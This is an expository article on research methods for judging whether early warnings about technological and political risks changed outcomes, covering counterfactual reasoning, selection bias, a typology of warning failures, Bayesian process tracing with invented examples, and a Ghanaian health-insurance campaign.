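# Methods for estimating whether early warnings about technological risk changed outcomes

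## What it means for a warning to change an outcome

People have often warned of a technology's dangers years before the harm was expected. Physicists foresaw nuclear weapons in the 1930s, chemists warned in the 1970s that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would thin the ozone layer, and programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail in the year 2000. From about 2000 to 2015, a few writers and researchers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or cause catastrophe. Governments and companies later acted on all of these subjects. They may have acted because of the warnings or for other reasons, or the warnings may only have led them to act sooner than they would have anyway.

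Choosing between these possibilities means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the warning or some other cause. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers have several ways of reconstructing it. Process tracing tests causal explanations of one case against detailed evidence from within it. Synthetic control builds a stand-in for an affected country or region from a weighted average of unaffected ones. Historians reason about how events would have gone if one thing had been different, physical scientists simulate the world without a given policy, and experimenters show a warning to some people and withhold it from others. Each method requires defining what counts as a warning and what counts as an effect.

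### Accuracy and influence

Even people who issue warnings professionally have not settled what a warning is. A review of the US intelligence agencies' field by National Intelligence University (2024) found that scholars and practitioners often use terms such as strategic, tactical and political warning in contradictory ways. Research on armed conflict offers a more workable idea. *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade, which can combine claims about what is likely to happen, why the recipient should care and what the recipient should do.

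A warning here is a message that someone deliberately sends to people who could act on it. A worrying figure in a table does not qualify until someone draws attention to it. In *Worse, Not Better?*, a study of the European Union's conflict-warning system, Brante, De Franco and colleagues (2011) complain that investigators look for early signs of a disaster but seldom check whether anyone turned those signs into a message, whether it reached its target, or whether the recipient understood it as a warning.

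Accuracy is how correctly a warning describes what may happen, why, when and with what consequences. Influence is the difference the warning makes to what people do. A warning can easily have one without the other. US intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war was wrong but helped make the case for invading. In early 2022, US intelligence correctly warned that Russia might invade Ukraine, but the French and German governments did not believe it. Ikani (2025) points out in *Beyond the Binary* that this was partly because they remembered Iraq.

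Most warnings about technology predict that harm will follow unless somebody acts. If a warning leads somebody to act and no harm follows, we can't tell from the absence of harm whether the forecast was sound.

### From warning to reduced harm

A warning reduces harm through a chain of steps. People with the power to respond must notice the warning, believe it and decide to act. Their decision must then change behaviour, and the changed behaviour must reduce the harm. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (2019), the opening chapter of Meyer and colleagues' book, covers the early steps by examining when warnings lead policymakers to pay more attention, shift their attitudes and mobilise.

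The links differ considerably in how much evidence they leave, and notice tends to leave the most, in letters, minutes and call logs. Ikani's account of Russian hacking before the 2016 US election shows how detailed this record can be, in a case where the warning was received but not believed. In September 2015 an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to report an intrusion and asked for its cybersecurity team. It had none, so the operator transferred the agent to a general help desk. In a later call the agent reached an employee who doubted that the caller worked for the FBI and, mainly for that reason, wrote only a brief, unalarming memo. The committee cooperated fully only in June 2016, after the damage was done.

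Researchers cannot observe belief directly, so they infer it from diaries, confidential correspondence, and what people did when acting meant giving something up. Decisions are recorded in dated texts, although the reasons officials give in public may be the ones that sound best. Officials who believe a warning may still not act on it, because they must weigh its urgency against every other demand on them. Brante and colleagues quote a saying that resources go to "the crocodile near the canoe, not the waterfall down the river". According to Leiden University's summary of a research project led by Ikani, warning problems frequently occur after analysts have identified the relevant signals.

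Statisticians can often measure a change in behaviour, for example in tonnes of a chemical produced or money spent on repairs. They can count the harm that occurred but not the harm that would have occurred otherwise, so they cannot measure the reduction in harm, which is the difference between the two.

Even if a complete paper trail shows that a minister read a report in March and signed a regulation in June, it cannot directly show whether the minister would have signed without the report.

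### Dependence, overdetermination and acceleration

The simplest test of whether a warning caused a policy is to ask whether the policy would have come about without it. If not, the policy depended counterfactually on the warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, the best-known counterfactual account of causation is the philosopher David Lewis's, published in 1973.

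Anyone applying the test has to specify exactly which warnings to remove. Removing one scientist's paper may change nothing if a rival laboratory was about to publish the same finding. Removing every warning of that kind is a much larger change to history and may well give a different answer. Warnings can therefore have mattered as a group even if no single one did.

The test also gives an odd result in cases of overdetermination, where two or more causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose that a scientist's warning and a cheap new substitute for a dangerous chemical reach a government in the same week, and that either would have been enough to produce a ban. If either were removed, the other would still produce the ban, so the ban depends on neither, even though something caused it. Hitchcock (2007) notes that many philosophers think such cases show that something can be a cause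 without the outcome depending on it, and adds that none of the many attempted solutions is entirely satisfactory. A related difficulty is preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome before another that would otherwise have produced it. According to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about how the 1973 theory handled preemption led Lewis to revise it fairly radically.

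The difference a warning makes is the useful quantity for someone deciding whether warnings are worth the effort, whichever theory of causation is right. In the example of the ban, that difference is zero. But backup causes rarely arrive in the same week. If the substitute had reached the market five years after the warning, the warning would have brought the ban forward by five years. Acceleration is the time by which a warning brings forward a response that would have come anyway. Overdetermination is the extreme case in which acceleration is zero, and at the opposite extreme the response would never have come without the warning.

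The cheap substitute is also a rival explanation, meaning another account of why the outcome occurred. A rival explanation may leave no role for the warning, if the government never read it, or may be compatible with the warning having contributed, if the substitute made it affordable to act on what the scientists had found. Showing that industry had its own reasons to act therefore does not by itself show that the warning had no effect.

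### Two worked examples

Some invented numbers show how much acceleration matters. A warning leads a government to adopt a policy, and the policy prevents 100 units of harm a year for 50 years. The units could be deaths, or millions of dollars. In total the policy prevents

100 × 50 = 5,000 units.

Without the warning, though, the government would have adopted the same policy five years later. Over the same 50 years the late policy would have been in force for 45, and would have prevented

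100 × 45 = 4,500 units.

The credit due to the warning is the difference, 500 units, not 5,000. If the harm is constant and the policy doesn't change, the credit equals the yearly harm prevented multiplied by the number of years by which the warning sped up the policy, however long the policy goes on working.

The whole estimate therefore depends on the five-year figure, which nobody can look up, and small doubts about it can change the result a lot. If there is a 90% chance that the policy would have come five years later and a 10% chance that it would never have come, the expected credit is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 950 units, nearly double the credit for a certain five-year delay. The calculation also assumes that an early year is worth the same as any other. Where damage accumulates or cannot be reversed, a five-year delay may do far more than 500 units of harm. It would do less if it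 led to a better-designed policy.

The other example concerns the chain. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the people in charge notice and believe a warning. If they do, there is a 0.4 probability that it leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. If they make that decision, there is a 0.5 probability that behaviour changes enough to reduce the harm. The probability that the warning reduces harm by this route is

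0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

None of the steps looks hopeless, but the warning has only a one in ten chance of succeeding. If success is worth 500 units, as in the earlier example, the expected value of issuing the warning is 50 units.

Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Using the general rate at which governments adopt such policies would be a mistake, because officials who believe a warning are more likely to act than officials in general. Raising each of the three guesses by 0.1 gives a product of 0.18, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.048, so modest disagreements about the steps can produce answers almost four times apart. Evidence can replace some of these guesses. If an archive shows that the officials did read and believe the warning, the 0.5 for that step becomes 1 and the product rises to 0.2. The calculation also covers only one route. A warning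 that officials ignore may still reach them later through newspapers or voters, and an estimate that leaves out such routes will be too low.

### Why past cases mislead

When a warning works, the disaster does not happen, and people conclude that there was never much to worry about. In Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. For example, a critic of Tabarrok's paper on pandemics cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as exaggerations, overlooking the treaty that cut the chemicals responsible. The same argument could be made about the Year 2000 bug, which passed quietly. But an averted disaster can look the same as one that was never going to happen, so counting a non-event as a success requires evidence about the mechanism of harm.

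The cases people remember are also a poor sample. Inquiries normally follow disasters, so they mostly turn up correct warnings that officials ignored. When officials heed a correct warning, there is no disaster to investigate, and the public forgets most mistaken warnings. A collection of remembered cases therefore makes warnings look more accurate and less influential than they are.

The best-known collection on technology and health, the European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons from early warnings* reports, consists mostly of cases where warnings existed and nobody took preventive action, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. The agency concedes in its introduction to the later volume that the 2001 report left out false positives, cases where a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. Hansen and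 Tickner's chapter was meant to fill that gap, and by The Nature Institute's count it examined 88 alleged false alarms. Intelligence studies have a similar slant. The CIA's *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) cites a complaint by the scholars Rose McDermott and Uri Bar-Joseph that case studies in the field focus primarily on failures. One reason, according to Ikani, is that successes are less visible and often stay classified.

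The problem is worse for unusual risks, because even the number of attempts is unknown. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for past efforts resembling work on AI risk. Each effort had to address a new problem, rely on a complex prediction, and begin at least fifteen years ahead, while leading scientists were largely unconcerned. The remedy also had to have little other use and offer little feedback along the way. Few such successes are known, which could mean that these efforts tend to fail or that hardly anyone has made one. AI Impacts argues that only a tendency to fail would justify pessimism. Two successes would be encouraging out of four attempts, but not out of two hundred.

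Hindsight distorts the cases that do survive. Once people know an outcome, it seems to have been predictable. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* describes how knowing the outcome also makes it harder to imagine how things could have gone otherwise.

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), a chapter in a book by Meyer and colleagues, re-examines the documents on the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, which many writers treat as the classic case of early and plentiful warnings that governments lacked the will to heed. It finds that most of the sources cited in earlier studies did not contain an actual warning, and that the sources gave a more ambiguous picture than those studies had claimed. The chapter attributes part of the earlier studies' overestimate of the warnings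 to hindsight.

Interviews do not solve this problem, because different people's memories are biased in different ways. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) concluded that analysts overestimate the quality of their past work while others underestimate its value, and that self-interest is not the only cause. If the same holds for warnings about technology, the people who issued the warnings will tend to overstate their influence, and the people who received them will tend to understate it.

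A warning's influence can also be harmful, so an estimate of its effect needs to give the direction as well as the size. Schneier (2012), in *The Problem of False Alarms*, relays the argument that tornado sirens had sounded so often in Joplin, Missouri, that residents learned not to act on them. Israeli leaders who received warnings before the 1973 Yom Kippur War hesitated to mobilise, partly because, according to Ikani, mobilising might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war. A troubling example from technology is the letter that Albert Einstein and the physicist Leó Szilárd sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, which warned that Germany might make atomic bombs and suggested that the United States pursue them.

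### Grading warnings by degree

Ikani, a political scientist at Leiden University, proposes a typology that grades a warning on three separate dimensions instead of simply calling it a success or a failure. The analytical dimension is whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension is whether the warning passed through the organisation to people who could act. The political dimension is whether those people took it seriously and considered it on its merits. Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure and complete failure.

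Ikani applied the typology to three cases, and no two came out alike.

| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| EU warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

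In the British case, planners expected a pandemic but prepared for influenza. The 2018 national risk assessment scored the impact of pandemic influenza at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. In the American case, the agencies had correctly identified the hackers, but the information took more than a year to reach senior people in the White House and the party. Before the annexation of Crimea, the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers warned their colleagues directly in the EU's highest foreign-policy forum, but other officials dismissed them as hawks on Russia. Better analysis would have done little for the Americans, and faster communication would have done little for the Europeans, so labeling all three cases "failure" would wrongly suggest that they needed the same fix.

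Whether a warning counts as a success depends on whose response is being graded. Ikani counts the US warning of early 2022 as a success because the Biden administration received, understood and accepted it, even though Russia went on to invade Ukraine. President Zelensky of Ukraine, who had the most at stake, did not believe the warning and complained that the Americans were hyping the threat and hurting the Ukrainian economy, as New Humanist's *The future of spycraft* recounts. In *Heed the warning*, Ikani names NATO members' failure to reconcile their divergent views as the decisive shortfall over Ukraine, and also over the fall of Kabul in 2021 and the Niger coup in 2023.

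The typology covers the steps from analysing a threat to considering a response, but not whether behaviour changed or harm fell. A warning can get full marks on the political dimension even if leaders reject it, provided they reject it on substance. All three graded cases also ended in the event that the warnings concerned, so the selection problem applies to them. Ikani used 23 public records, including official inquiries and leaked documents, which showed who had warned whom and when. Researchers can use such records to find where a warning stalled. To show that a warning made a difference once it got through, they have to check the rival explanations against the same records.

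## Process tracing: testing explanations inside a single case

Process tracing depends on evidence that helps distinguish one explanation from another, which Collier (2011) calls diagnostic evidence in *Understanding Process Tracing*. A doctor uses the same reasoning when ordering a blood test to distinguish between two possible illnesses. Researchers have used the method to study both a health campaign and warnings of war.

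An invented case illustrates the steps. In 1970, chemists send a health ministry a report warning that an industrial solvent is seeping into groundwater. In 1973, a storage tank leaks and poisons the wells of a small town. In 1975, parliament bans the solvent. A company that makes a substitute lobbies for a ban throughout these years. The researcher wants to know whether the ban would have come by 1975 without the chemists' report.

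### From the outcome to its traces

The researcher starts by stating the outcome precisely, as in "Parliament banned the sale of the solvent in June 1975", so that any explanation has to fit a specific action and date. "The government acted" is too loose, because almost any cause could produce some sort of action. Collier treats careful description as a foundation of the method, and advises researchers to describe the situation well at particular moments before trying to explain how it changed.

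Details of the outcome can also point to its cause. Wang (2026) argues that different causes may produce the same general type of outcome but typically give it different features. If the chemists had warned about a whole family of solvents, and the tank held only one of them, a ban on the whole family would look more like a response to the report than to the leak. Wang offers this as a partial solution to the basic problem that judging a causal link inside one case seems to require evidence about what would have happened without the supposed cause.

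Next, the researcher writes each rival explanation as a sequence of events. If the report was responsible, officials would have read it, ordered their own groundwater tests, found the solvent and begun drafting a bill, probably before the leak. If the leak was responsible, the ministry would have done little until 1973, then drafted a bill in a hurry after newspapers covered the poisoned wells and members of parliament demanded action. If lobbying was responsible, the company's representatives would have met the minister and supplied arguments or wording that ended up in the bill.

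Each sequence should have left traces. The report explanation predicts an entry in the ministry's mail register, invoices for groundwater tests and perhaps a draft bill older than the leak. The leak explanation predicts few documents in the files before 1973 and a burst of parliamentary questions afterwards. Lobbying would show up in the minister's appointment diary and in passages common to the company's letters and the bill. It helps to write these predictions down before opening the archive, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the favoured explanation had predicted whatever turned up. Failing to find a predicted trace also counts as evidence.

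### The four tests

In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four tests, which *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences* (2012) later developed. The tests differ in whether an explanation must leave a particular trace if it is true, and whether anything else could have left that trace.

A straw in the wind is evidence that fits one explanation slightly better than its rivals. An example is the minister mentioning the chemists' report when introducing the solvent bill. This is a little more likely if the report prompted the bill, but ministers often cite scientists whatever their real reasons. If the minister had not mentioned the report, that would be equally weak evidence that it did not prompt the bill.

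A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain viable. If the report caused the ban, it must have reached the ministry before officials committed to banning the solvent. Proof that they had committed to the ban in 1969 would rule out the report as its cause. Showing that the report arrived in time would support the explanation only weakly, because ministries ignore many of the reports they receive.

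A smoking gun is a trace that would be very hard to account for if the explanation were false. An example would be a confidential memo in which the minister tells a colleague that the ministry would not have acted on the solvent without the report. Such a memo would be strong evidence that the warning mattered, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that it didn't, since ministers seldom write such things down.

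A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose cabinet rules required a sealed note with every bill, recording the consideration that had decided it, and ministers always filled in these notes honestly. A note naming the report would confirm the warning's role and eliminate the other explanations, while a note naming the leak would do the reverse. Collier relays the observation that single tests of this kind are rare in social science, but that several tests together can sometimes support one explanation and eliminate the rest.

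Which test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the researcher assumes. Collier illustrates this with "Silver Blaze", the Sherlock Holmes story about a missing racehorse and its dead trainer. One suspect, Fitzroy Simpson, is timid, and the trainer died from a savage blow to the head. Collier explains that a reader who assumes a timid person could never strike such a blow will treat Simpson's timidity as a failed hoop test and clear him, while a reader who thinks it merely unlikely will treat it as a straw in the wind.

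Tests of the same type also vary in difficulty. Mahoney's example is the Indian state of Kerala, where the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that women had relatively high status. High status ought to raise female literacy and life expectancy. Poor regions seldom do well on these measures, so Kerala's good figures supported the argument more than passing a hoop test usually does. Failing to find a smoking gun matters more when traces of that kind are common. If ministers in the invented country habitually recorded their reasons in private memos, the missing memo would count against the claim that the warning influenced them.

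Mahoney shows that one event caused another by breaking the connection into shorter links that are easier to judge. Drèze and Sen argued that Kerala's women would not have gained their status without extensive female education, and that this education would not have existed without the state's progressive public policy. If both claims are right, the women's status depended on the policy. In the solvent case, the ban depended on the report if parliament would not have passed the ban without the ministry's groundwater tests, and the ministry would not have ordered those tests without the report.

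That argument is valid, but its premises are hard to establish. The groundwater tests must have been necessary for the ban even in a world without the report, where the tank would still have leaked and the leak might have led parliament to a ban in some other way. Showing that the tests were important in what actually happened doesn't establish this.

### Working out the probabilities

Words such as "strong" and "slight" can hide disagreement, so many methodologists now express the tests through Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Its most convenient form uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

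posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the researcher sees the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence that seems to fit an explanation can therefore still count against it, if the rival fits the evidence better.

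Say that the researcher starts with a 25% probability that the warning mattered, in the sense that there would have been no ban by 1975 without it. The prior odds are 0.25 / 0.75, or 1/3. The researcher thinks that a memo like the minister's would turn up with probability 0.3 if the warning mattered and 0.02 if it did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 15. If the memo turns up, the posterior odds are

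1/3 × 15 = 5,

or five to one, which is a probability of about 83%. If it does not turn up, the relevant probabilities are those of not finding it, 0.7 and 0.98. The posterior odds are then

1/3 × (0.7 / 0.98) ≈ 0.24,

which is a probability of about 19%. Finding the memo transforms the researcher's view, and failing to find it hardly changes it.

The mail register gives the opposite pattern. The researcher looks for an entry showing that the report arrived before drafting began, and estimates the probability of finding one at 0.95 if the warning mattered, allowing for careless clerks, and 0.5 if it did not. Finding the entry multiplies the odds that the warning mattered by 1.9 and raises the probability to about 39%. Not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers the probability to about 3%.

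With invented figures for the other two tests, all four fit on one scale. Each row starts from 25%.

| Test | Chance of the trace if the warning mattered | Chance if it did not | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind (the speech) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop (the mail register) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 39% | 3% |
| Smoking gun (the memo) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 83% | 19% |
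| Doubly decisive (the sealed note) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 94% | 2% |

The likelihood ratios from separate tests multiply. A register entry and a memo together raise the odds from 1/3 to 1/3 × 1.9 × 15 = 9.5, a probability of about 90%. Mahoney points out that weak evidence can also accumulate. Five independent straws like the speech, all pointing the same way, would raise the probability from 25% to about 72%.

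A researcher's final confidence in a claim depends heavily on their initial confidence. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) developed a Bayesian framework that combines evidence from within cases with statistical comparisons across many cases. They warn in the supplementary materials against general statements about how decisive each type of test is, because that depends on prior beliefs as well as on the evidence. A researcher who began at 2% would reach only 23% after finding the memo, because most of the evidence that appears to confirm a very unlikely claim is misleading. One who began at 90% would still be at 47% after the mail register failed to show the report.

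Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound. The measure is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 100 is 20. They suggest calling evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000. In sound, 30 decibels is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. The minister's memo reaches only about 12 decibels. By their standard, much of what scholars call smoking-gun evidence is helpful but not decisive. They criticize one published example because its ratio of 4 amounts to only 6 decibels.

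### Rivals that can both be true

The calculation so far has compared "the warning mattered" with "the warning did not matter". Fairfield and Charman object to such comparisons because an explanation can be false in many ways, and the same evidence may be likely under some of them and very unlikely under others. They advise researchers to name the alternatives.

In the solvent case, the researcher could divide the remaining 75% into 50% for the claim that the leak would have brought the ban by 1975 anyway and 25% for the claim that lobbying would have. The memo is almost inconceivable if the leak was enough, so its probability there is 0.005. It is less surprising if the minister was doing the company a favour and wanted a scientific excuse, so its probability there is 0.05. The weighted average is

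(0.50 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.02,

the same figure as before, and the warning again ends at 83%. But the leak has fallen from 50% to about 3%, while lobbying has fallen only from 25% to about 14%. The researcher now knows that the next place to look is the company's correspondence.

Fairfield and Charman demonstrate the point with a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy benefiting the rich. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave in because the president publicly challenged it to support the reform when inequality had become a prominent issue in the presidential campaign. One rival explanation was that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another was that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005, because fewer of their assets qualified for the subsidy.

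Members of the governing coalition told Fairfield that they had considered abolishing the subsidy several times before but gave up each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman scored this testimony at 30 decibels in favour of the appeal over the consensus explanation. That is close to decisive, and they scored it so high because the same institutions should have produced agreement on the earlier occasions too. They scored it at only 3 decibels, a ratio of about 2, in favour of the appeal over the reduced-stakes explanation, so it did little to separate those two.

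Rival explanations can sometimes both be true. In *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, Zaks (2017) observes that existing guidance on process tracing covers only mutually exclusive explanations, which are "exceedingly rare" in social science. Zaks classifies the relations between explanations as mutually exclusive, coincident, congruent or inclusive. Mutually exclusive explanations cannot both be true, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. The other three categories cover different ways in which explanations can coexist, so evidence for one may not count against the other. Zaks reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, an 1898 confrontation between Britain and France, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the relations between the rival explanations were clear.

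A warning and an accident can both influence policy in several ways. The chemists' report may have determined which solvents parliament banned, while the leak led it to add rules on storage tanks. Both may have pushed officials towards the same decision, in which case a record of general alarm in the ministry supports both explanations. Or the leak may have sent officials back to a report they had filed and forgotten in 1970, so proof that the leak mattered would help show that the warning mattered too.

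Fairfield and Charman make overlapping explanations mutually exclusive by listing each possible combination as a separate explanation. The report and the leak have four possible combinations.

| Explanation | Ban by 1975 without the report? | Ban by 1975 without the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the report was needed | No | Yes |
| Only the leak was needed | Yes | No |
| Both were needed | No | No |
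| Neither was needed | Yes | Yes |

The report made a difference to the 1975 ban if the answer in the middle column is no, whatever the leak did. The last row includes cases of overdetermination. In a supplement to *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021) add that Bayes' rule holds universally because it only rearranges a basic rule of probability. But Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that a more complex set of explanations makes the likelihoods harder to judge. Few documents would clearly separate "both were needed" from "only the report was needed".

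Rohlfing (2014), in *Comparative Hypothesis Testing Via Process Tracing*, makes a related objection to the doubly decisive test. The standard reading treats a trace that only one explanation predicts as if it contradicted the others. Only the report explanation predicts invoices for groundwater tests in 1971, but a ministry that had paid for such tests could still have ignored the results until the leak. To rule out the leak explanation, the researcher needs evidence that contradicts it, such as a bill that already had a guaranteed majority the day before the tank failed.

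Rohlfing also distinguishes between theoretical and empirical uniqueness. In theory, a sudden round of ministry meetings could follow either a warning or an accident. In a country that had no accident, the same meetings would point much more clearly to the warning. This gives researchers a reason to choose cases where the main rival cause was absent.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics object that somebody has to make up the numbers. This is a serious objection because small differences between low probabilities can greatly change the result. If the chance of finding the memo when the warning did not matter is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the posterior probability falls from 83% to 67%, and at 0.1 it is only 50%. Few historians could say with confidence whether 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1 is right. Fairfield and Charman concede that probabilities in this kind of research "cannot be unambiguously specified",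 and that putting numbers on vague words may simply disguise the vagueness.

Supporters reply that researchers make these judgments anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, cites Macartan Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes the judgments transparent and more reliable. Researchers whose confidence in an explanation rises from 25% to 95% because of one document have implicitly accepted a likelihood ratio of 57, and critics can ask them to defend that figure. Researchers can also publish their likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

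Humphreys and Jacobs treat the probabilities as uncertain. In one of their examples, a clue has a probability of 0.1 if the cause had no effect, and the researcher has no idea how probable the clue is if it did. Spreading belief evenly between 0 and 1 gives an average of 0.5, so finding the clue still multiplies the odds that the cause had an effect by 5. Fairfield and Charman answer that only the average matters within a single case, so somebody still has to choose it.

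The defence that explicit numbers make reasoning transparent is partly persuasive. Such numbers help show where two scholars disagree, which is where Fairfield and Charman expect them to be most valuable. But they cannot make a guess accurate, and they take a lot of work. The Bayesian appendix on the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that reform and three other cases.

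Another objection is that pieces of evidence may not be independent. If the researcher finds two memos crediting the report and multiplies the odds by 15 for each, the probability rises to about 99%. But if one official copied the other's account, the second memo adds almost no information, and the probability should stay at about 83%. To avoid this error, the researcher can ask how probable each new piece of evidence is given everything already used. In the Chilean case, Fairfield and Charman counted supporting statements by a finance official and the former president as one piece of evidence, because the two had presumably discussed the reform and would share a view of it. They admit that tracking every such connection may not be feasible.

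Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as evidence that a source made a claim, then asking how likely the source would have been to make it under each explanation. A minister would be likely to credit the scientists in a memoir if they were responsible, but nearly as likely to do so if the minister had really been helping a company. The private memo needs the same scrutiny, especially if the minister expected historians to read it.

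Critics also worry that researchers classify the tests after seeing the evidence and call a document a smoking gun because it supports their view. Collier accepts that the classification depends on assumptions, and describes the categories as a useful heuristic while warning against applying them rigidly. Fairfield and Charman would drop them, arguing that evidence differs in degree, not in kind. Fairfield had earlier written an appendix using the named tests, and they replaced it with one based on explicit probabilities. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* keeps the names but treats the tests as zones in a continuous space.

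A researcher can still choose convenient probabilities after seeing the evidence. Recording them before the search helps, but a surprising document may suggest a new explanation. Fairfield and Charman's rule is then to add it to the list, assign fresh priors and redo the whole analysis.

Missing archives weaken some tests much more than others. Suppose a flood destroyed four-fifths of the ministry's papers at random. The chance of finding the memo falls to 0.06 if the warning mattered and 0.004 if it did not. The ratio is still 15, so a surviving memo is just as strong evidence as before. But the hoop test becomes almost useless. Before the flood, a missing register entry would have cut the probability that the warning mattered from 25% to 3%, whereas now the drop is only to 23%, because the flood is the most likely reason the entry is missing.

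Records are seldom missing at random. Officials who ignored a warning may have destroyed their copies, and cautious ones may never have put anything in writing. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021) therefore advise researchers to reconstruct how the people involved decided whether to leave evidence of their actions and motives. For a recent warning about a commercial technology, that could mean learning what a company's lawyers told its staff about email.

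Even complete records may show less than they seem to. According to *The Use of Clues*, a set of lecture slides on process tracing, evidence that the intermediate steps took place does little to show that a cause produced an outcome, and it does less when the chain of steps is long. Evidence that a step did not happen can be much stronger. Warnings usually have to pass through many people, so process tracing will often be better at ruling out a warning's influence than at establishing it.

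Process tracing can explain how and why a cause produced an effect, but it cannot estimate the net effect, according to *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from the International Institute for Environment and Development. Better archives would not remove this limit. In the solvent case, the researcher is 83% confident that there would have been no ban by 1975 without the report. That claim could be true whether the report brought the ban forward by six months or by thirty years. Draft bills and parliamentary timetables may narrow that range, but to estimate how much harm the ban prevented, the researcher also needs some measure of what would have happened to the groundwater without the ban.

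## Process tracing in use: a health campaign and warnings of war

In March 2011 a coalition of Ghanaian organisations and the British charity Oxfam warned that Ghana's National Health Insurance Scheme was failing most of the population. The World Bank and the authority that ran the scheme had claimed it covered about two-thirds of Ghanaians. In a press release, *Don't copy Ghana's health insurance* (2011), Oxfam put the figure at fewer than one in five. Through its Universal Health Care Campaign, the coalition sought free care for everyone, paid for from taxes.

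The authority objected to Oxfam's warning, claiming among other things that Ghana had already tried tax-funded care after independence and found it unsustainable, and Oxfam (2011) published a reply. The Center for Global Development's *Really Oxfam?* (2011) also complained that Oxfam had ignored representative household surveys and evaluations of the scheme. Officials who wanted to dismiss the warning could therefore cite a respectable critic.

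### What the campaign changed

In *Effectiveness Review* (2013), written for Oxfam, Stedman-Bryce used process tracing to evaluate the campaign. Barbara Befani, who later reworked the study, describes it in a 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish aid-research body, as the first use of process tracing in development evaluation that she knew of. The review examined, among other outcomes, whether the member organisations had become better at working together, whether the authority had changed how it counted its members, and whether politicians had come to support free care before the 2012 elections.

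Each had rival explanations. The organisations might have been cooperating already, or another campaign might have brought them together. The authority might have been revising its count anyway. In *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps*, Punton and Welle (2015) sort Stedman-Bryce's evidence using the four tests. They class the increase in advocacy for free care after the coalition published its report as straw-in-the-wind evidence. There had been little coordinated advocacy before, so the claim that the campaign brought the organisations together passed a hoop test. They judge that these findings together justify reasonable confidence in the claim.

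The smoking gun was a statement by the head of Ghana's delegation at a ministerial meeting in Geneva. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, he or she said the report had been very helpful and had "prompted us to revise our figures". The government now believed the scheme covered 34% of the population, not 67%. Punton and Welle consider this strong evidence because the authority had at first dismissed the report, and they think it highly unlikely that the delegation would have credited a report that had not influenced it.

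The statement is good but not conclusive evidence. The campaign's coordinator was in the room, and a government may like to be seen listening to its critics. But the delegation was admitting to an international audience that its old figure had been about twice the true one, and it probably wouldn't have embarrassed itself that way just to be polite.

The dates are more troubling, because official coverage figures switched from a cumulative count to a count of people with valid cards in 2010, and the coalition launched its report in March 2011. If officials chose the new method in 2010, the report came too late to cause that choice, though it may have made them quicker to accept the lower numbers. If they chose it later and applied it to the 2010 data, the report could have been the cause. Minutes of the decision would be better evidence on this than a speech.

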